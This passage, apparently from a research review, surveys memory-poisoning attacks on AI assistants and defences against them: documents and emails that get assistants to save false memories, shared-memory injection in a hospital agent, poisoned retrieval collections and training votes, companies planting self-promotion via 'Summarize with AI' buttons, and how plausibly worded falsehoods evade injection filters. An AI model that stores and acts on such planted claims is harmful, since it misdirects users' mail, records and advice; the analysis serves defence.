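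Editing a model's weights changes what it recalls more reliably than what it infers. After an edit changes someone's city from Seattle to Austin, the model may name the new city but still give the wrong state or time zone. Studies in 2023 and 2024 documented such failures on questions that combine several facts. Edits can also change related facts that should have stayed the same. Shepard's 2026 review of the field still lists the failure to carry edits through to inferred facts as a common problem. Weights also have no field for a fact's source or date, so reversing an edit later would require another edit, with its own side effects.

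All the memory systems tested here keep personal facts outside the model's weights, which is the sensible design for data that people have a right to correct. This design does not help with facts the model learned in training, such as those about public figures. Even if the model can look these up in a corrected record, it may give the old fact when a question does not prompt it to look.

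## Attack studies and incidents: corrections used to poison memory

An assistant that updates its memory whenever somebody says a fact has changed will sometimes store an attacker's false claim. An email saying that a colleague has a new address may be true, or it may come from somebody who wants to receive the colleague's mail. The right defence depends on who writes the false entry and who it harms.

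| Who writes it | What they write | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| A user | A false fact about themselves, such as a higher income | The lender or agency that relies on it |
| A user | A false fact in a memory or model that many people share | Other users |
| An outsider | A false fact about a user, in a document the assistant reads | That user |
| A company | Praise for itself | People who ask for advice, and the company's rivals |

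Research on memory poisoning barely addresses the first case, strategic misreporting, because it usually treats the user as the person to protect. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) assumes that the user is fully trustworthy, and its defence gives the user's own statements the highest trust scores. A lender that used this defence would place the most trust in the loan applicant, who stands to gain from reporting a false income.

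### How a document becomes a memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four ways in which outside text can enter an agent's memory:

- The text tells the agent to remember something.
- The developer has told the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the text seems useful.
- The agent summarises a long conversation, and the summary includes the text.
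- The agent finishes a task and writes down the steps, including one that an attacker suggested.

They also identify nine weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Two are in the models, which cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data or keep track of where a statement came from. Two are in the developers' instructions, which are vague about what to save and don't require the agent to treat outside text differently when it writes a summary. The other five are in the surrounding software. For example, it doesn't check entries before the agent stores them, and an attacker can trigger a summary by making a document very long.

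The MPBench benchmark tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with 3,240 attacks, using the same model for both. OpenClaw stored the false content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, it influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. The gap in storage was widest for plausible false facts that contained no command, which OpenClaw stored 8% of the time and Hermes 65%. Hermes saves more readily and loads its saved memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. Because OpenClaw saves less readily, it probably also misses more true corrections, but MPBench does not measure that.

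Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested stronger models against an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only a document, web page or email that the user asks the assistant to read. Its text gets the assistant to save something false about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a wish to have exported files sent to a certain website. The false memory may have no effect until a later conversation in which the attacker plays no part.

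The attack works only if the assistant saves the false memory, retrieves it later and acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these stages separately. To measure retrieval and action, they put the false memory into the store themselves, so that they could fully test even models that seldom saved one. The table covers assistants that decide for themselves what to save, and later conversations related to the false memory.

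| | Memories meant to change answers: saved | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved | Memories meant to change actions: saved | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 91% | 69% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 90% | 83% | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96% | 95% | 85% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

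Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom saved a memory meant to change its actions, but it usually obeyed one that was already stored. Its resistance therefore came almost entirely from not saving such memories, and saving even one could do lasting harm.

Over all three stages and six models in the study, the attack changed 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related tasks. It changed at most 1% of unrelated conversations and 5% of unrelated tasks. Promotional memories were among the easiest to plant, and false personal attributes were among the hardest.

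The researchers also retried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. This shows that the attacks worked on the public products as well as on laboratory copies, but the researchers picked attacks that had already worked, so 96% is not a general success rate.

Torres and colleagues sent false information by email and calendar invitation to agents built on five memory systems and four models. On average, the agents stored about 98% of the false entries and acted on about 60%. In one scenario, an email gives a false new address for a colleague, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail there. Spam filters are a weak defence because somebody who knows the company can write a message that looks like a genuine notice.

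### Changing what other people are told

Some agents keep one memory for all their users. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user could poison such a memory just by sending messages, an attack they called MINJA. In one version, the attacker tells a hospital's agent that patient A's data has moved to patient B's record. The agent acts on this claim and saves its reasoning as an example. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent finds the example and looks up patient B.

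In tests on hospital, shopping and question-answering agents, the MINJA attack got 98.2% of its false entries into memory and misdirected 76.8% of the later requests it targeted. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the agents ran on older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The agents' memories also held few genuine entries that could be retrieved instead of the false ones.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on a health-record agent under more realistic conditions. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. When the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient, it succeeded less than 7% of the time. The agent retrieved only the three closest matches, and these were usually genuine entries. When it retrieved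 ten, the attack's success rate rose to 38%.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out on a real hospital system with a large memory. That may be too optimistic, because they tested only one pair of patients and a simple method of matching text. In Dong and colleagues' tests, raising the number of genuine requests from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 31% on one hospital database, but only from 96% to 89% on another.

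Relying on older entries to crowd out a false one can also block a true correction. Hospitals sometimes merge duplicate records. If patient A's data really had moved, the same six entries could crowd out the true notice, and the agent would keep using the old record.

Many companies also let assistants search a shared collection of documents, such as help pages. An attacker who adds a false page can mislead everyone who asks about its subject. PoisonedRAG, an early study of such attacks, tuned its texts to rank highly in searches. It planted five texts for each targeted question and succeeded about 90% of the time, according to Karunanidhi (2026) in *Utility Under Attack*. Karunanidhi found that attackers don't need this tuning. Plain false statements making up just 1.2% of an agent's memory cut its accuracy on a standard test from 85% to 30%.

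Users can also change the model itself, because developers use people's votes on answers as training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can write questions and vote on the model's answers, but cannot write the answers. The attacker asks questions that lead the model to give a false answer some of the time, then votes for the false answers. To simulate this, Hillel and colleagues trained a small open model on 200 such votes mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones.

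On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the trained model picked the false statement 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the increases.

The model mostly left out the false facts when it answered in its own words. They appeared in only 16% of its answers, even when the attacker cast half of 10,000 votes. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers after just 200 malicious votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. Commercial developers may filter votes in ways the simulation left out, so the study shows a weakness in the training method rather than a successful attack on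 a real product.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The best-documented attempts outside the laboratory come from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the text includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests put whole passages of marketing copy into memory.

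Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. They traced the trend to free tools that let a website add such a button with almost no effort.

Microsoft counted attempts, but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the recommendation or whether anybody got different advice as a result. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. Microsoft thought the variety of cases suggested that the practice was already widespread, but 31 companies are weak evidence for that. The researchers looked only at links in email traffic, so they could have missed many buttons that nobody had emailed.

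The method is still dangerous because a user has little reason to connect a recommendation with a button they clicked weeks earlier. It could also plant false information about the user, although none of the examples Microsoft published did so.

### Why filtering by wording fails

Dash and colleagues used MPBench to test four existing filters for prompt injection (hiding instructions to a model in text it reads). "Obvious" attacks contain a command or repeat the same claim many times, while "plausible" ones read like ordinary facts or records of past work.

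| Filter | Obvious attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than attacks. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised the share of plausible attacks it caught to 47%, but it then flagged 5.3% of harmless text. If true corrections resembled that harmless text, a lender that used the retrained PIGuard on 1,000 true corrections and 50 plausible false ones would reject 53 of the true corrections and 23 of the false ones, and let the other 27 false ones through.

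Prompt injections can get past a filter when they aren't worded as commands. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the attacks that used commanding language but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request.

Karunanidhi's experiment shows why better filters would not solve the problem. The filter caught 83% of hidden instructions in outside text and rarely flagged harmless text, but it rejected none of 360 plain false memories. One false memory was that a user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the user had 20. The filter could not have rejected it without access to the correct number, since somebody correcting 15 to 20 would use the same words with a different figure. Karunanidhi develops the memory product that failed this test, which makes the result more convincing.

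Asking a model to rate its trust in an entry has the same weakness. Sunil and colleagues had models give each candidate memory a trust score. In a run with GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, including the genuine ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 candidates and gave them all perfect scores, although 54 were poisoned.

A filter that catches most instances of a known attack can still be a poor choice if it also blocks genuine corrections. Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o to flag any message suggesting that one patient's data was under another's name, and it caught 131 of 135 attacks on one hospital database. With that instruction, it would presumably also flag every genuine notice of a merged record. When they asked it to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any such claim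 against a reliable database, which is much better because it tests whether the claim is true.

### Limiting what a claim can change

The simplest defence is to let people's corrections affect only their own accounts. MINJA depends on a shared memory, so separate memories would stop it unless the attacker took over the victim's account. Torres and colleagues cite a June 2026 news report of such takeovers, in which hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into giving them access.

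Separate memories also stop true corrections from spreading. A nurse who discovers that two records belong to the same patient could fix this only in their own account, and a doctor using the same agent would still see the old version. A good compromise is to apply the nurse's correction to their own account immediately and send it to a records clerk before it reaches anyone else.

Some systems back each entry's provenance label with a cryptographic signature, so the software can later check who wrote the entry. But *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that if an attacker takes over a plugin that has permission to write to memory, the plugin's false entries will carry valid signatures.

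Source labels can also get lost. If an assistant summarises a malicious web page and the software records the assistant as the author, the page's false claim gets more trust than it should. A summary should therefore keep the label of its least trusted source, although this means one doubtful sentence can make an otherwise accurate summary less trusted.

A developer can also separate data from instructions by marking outside text as untrusted and telling the model not to save anything from it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false memories meant to change answers without this defence and 4.6% with it. Even with the defence, GPT-5.4 saved 70% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 79%. An automatically refined set of warnings worked better on some models, cutting Kimi K2.6's rate from 95% to 6%, but an attack adapted to those warnings raised it to 65%.

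The refined warnings did not stop assistants from saving facts when users directly asked them to. That result is reassuring, but it covers only corrections that users make in their own words. A ban on saving anything from outside text would also block a true correction in a letter from the user's bank, unless the user repeated it to the assistant. That seems acceptable for a personal assistant, but a lender's software could hardly work that way because it gets most of its information from documents.

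A more direct way to deal with plausible falsehoods is to hold a claim as pending until something else confirms it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that a claim should gain authority only if two independent trusted sources support it, such as an internal register and a bank's confirmation, or if the user approves the specific action that depends on it. Two copies of the same web page would not count. Karunanidhi reports that the proposal stopped every attack in its tests without any loss of legitimate use.

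That result cannot hold for true claims that lack a second source. These claims must wait for someone to investigate, and if nobody does, the system has in effect refused them. User approval does not help a lender here, because the user may be lying.

### Trusting some sources less

A system can store every claim but rank those from less trusted sources lower when it searches. Karunanidhi's product scores each memory by adding points for similarity to the question and points for the trustworthiness of the source. At its original setting, the points for trust could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false memories gained 0.32 in similarity because their wording resembled the questions, so ranking by trust made no detectable difference.

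Karunanidhi then raised the penalty for an untrusted source to 0.245 points, while similarity could add at most 0.45 points. To outrank a trusted entry, an untrusted one now had to be more similar by about 0.54 (0.245/0.45) on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test where most of the untrusted content was harmless, the larger penalty raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%.

In another test, the true answers came from untrusted sources. The system retrieved none of them across 120 questions, and its accuracy was 4%. This is probably the closest thing to a measurement of how many true corrections are lost. Karunanidhi designed the test to expose the problem, so a real memory with a mixture of sources should do better. But a new correction will often have only an untrusted source while the old error has a trusted one, as when a borrower disputes a bank's ledger.

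Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of search results that untrusted entries can fill, but has not built this. If the software retrieved ten entries and reserved two places for untrusted ones, a false claim could not push out the trusted entries, and a true correction would still have a chance of being seen. The software would then need to mark the untrusted entries for the model, which would have to look for confirmation before acting on them.

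*Membrane* (2026) describes a defence for agents that stores examples of safe and unsafe requests and learns from feedback. Attackers who poisoned 20% of the feedback raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 10.8% to 15.4%. Cutting the weight of unvetted entries to a tenth kept a stronger attacker, who could write directly to the store, from getting any planted entries retrieved. It would presumably also keep genuine but unvetted feedback from being retrieved.

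The defence that Torres and colleagues built uses a model to check entries both before storing them and after retrieving them. In its strictest version, the model scores each new entry from 0 to 1 on seven points, and the software rejects anything that looks too likely to cause harm. For the rest, it calculates

F = 0.6C + 0.4N

where C is the average score for source and sensitivity, and N is the average for four other points, including whether the entry contradicts existing memories. It rejects an entry if F is below 0.4.

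Suppose a client really has changed its bank details, and the notice passes the first test for harm. The notice scores 0.3 for source because it comes from a client, and 0 for sensitivity because it overrides sensitive data, so C is 0.15. If the other points average 0.7, F is 0.37 and the software rejects the true correction. If the user had typed in the same details, the source score would have been 1 and F would have been 0.58, enough to pass this stage. The formula lowers an entry's score for contradicting what is on file, which nearly every correction does.

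This version admitted an average of 15% of the false entries with the three stronger models, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the check at retrieval kept the attack's overall success rate below 12% with the stronger models and at about 20% with Llama. The attackers did not know about the defence, so these figures are probably a best case.

The agents became only slightly less useful, typically losing 0.01 to 0.04 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the right ones. The test included genuine changes, such as extended deadlines and new contact details. But the average also covers questions about facts that never changed, so it could hide a larger loss on true corrections.

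Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested how several defences behave when nobody attacks. The test used five long conversations with 255 questions and was run three times. A model that screened messages before storage blocked only 0.4% of them. A model that checked memories after retrieval rejected 2.2%, but because it judged the same memories again for each question, it withheld at least one memory on 15% of the questions. A reviewer judged only 2 of 50 rejections to be justified.

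Neither check detectably reduced the accuracy of the answers, though the test could have missed a drop of a few percentage points. Withholding a memory often does no harm if the question doesn't depend on it or another memory contains the same fact. A correction is less likely to have a duplicate, so withholding one could do more harm. Bhowmik also tested a rule that blocked anything not from the user, but every message in the test counted as the user's, so the rule never blocked anything and its effect on accuracy remains unknown.

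### Limiting one person's votes

A developer that trains a model on votes can limit each person's influence. A percentage limit would not be enough, because Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes rather than their share. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false financial news 73% of the time. A cap of 1% of the votes per person would have let nearly all of the malicious votes through.

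A fixed limit works better. If each account could cast only five votes on a subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to cast 100. Experts lose the most from such a limit. A pharmacist who marks 60 wrong answers about drug doses would have 55 of those votes ignored, although they may be the most valuable ones the developer receives. The developer could send the extra votes to a reviewer instead.

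### Finding and removing a planted entry

Many assistants let users see what they have stored. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, users can delete individual memories or turn the memory feature off. Letting users review memories loses almost no true corrections, since the assistant saves as much as before and users remove only what looks wrong. But it depends on users checking, and although they may spot a strange brand recommendation, they could easily miss a wrong digit in a colleague's address.

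A lender should also let applicants see their entries but not delete them at will, because an applicant could remove a genuine default as easily as a planted one.

Once somebody finds a false entry, the operator has to undo its effects. Suppose an assistant reads a malicious document on 1 March and the user notices the attack on 1 April. In that month the assistant has saved 40 entries: 2 false ones from the document, 3 summaries based partly on them, and 35 unrelated ones that include 5 true corrections. Restoring a February backup would remove the false entries and the summaries, but it would also remove the 35 unrelated entries, and the 5 corrected errors would return.

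If the software has recorded where each entry came from and what depends on it, the operator can delete the 2 false entries, rebuild the 3 summaries from their remaining sources, and keep the other 35. *Membrane* makes this easier by storing entries as readable text that a person can delete one at a time. The operator should also block the original document, or the assistant may read it again and save the same claims. Rolling back the memory cannot recall an email the assistant has already sent to the attacker.

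Votes that have already changed a model are harder to roll back, because there is no separate entry to delete. The developer can return to an earlier version, but then the model loses everything it has since learned from other people's votes. If the developer has kept the votes with a record of who cast them, it can leave out the attacker's and train again on the rest.
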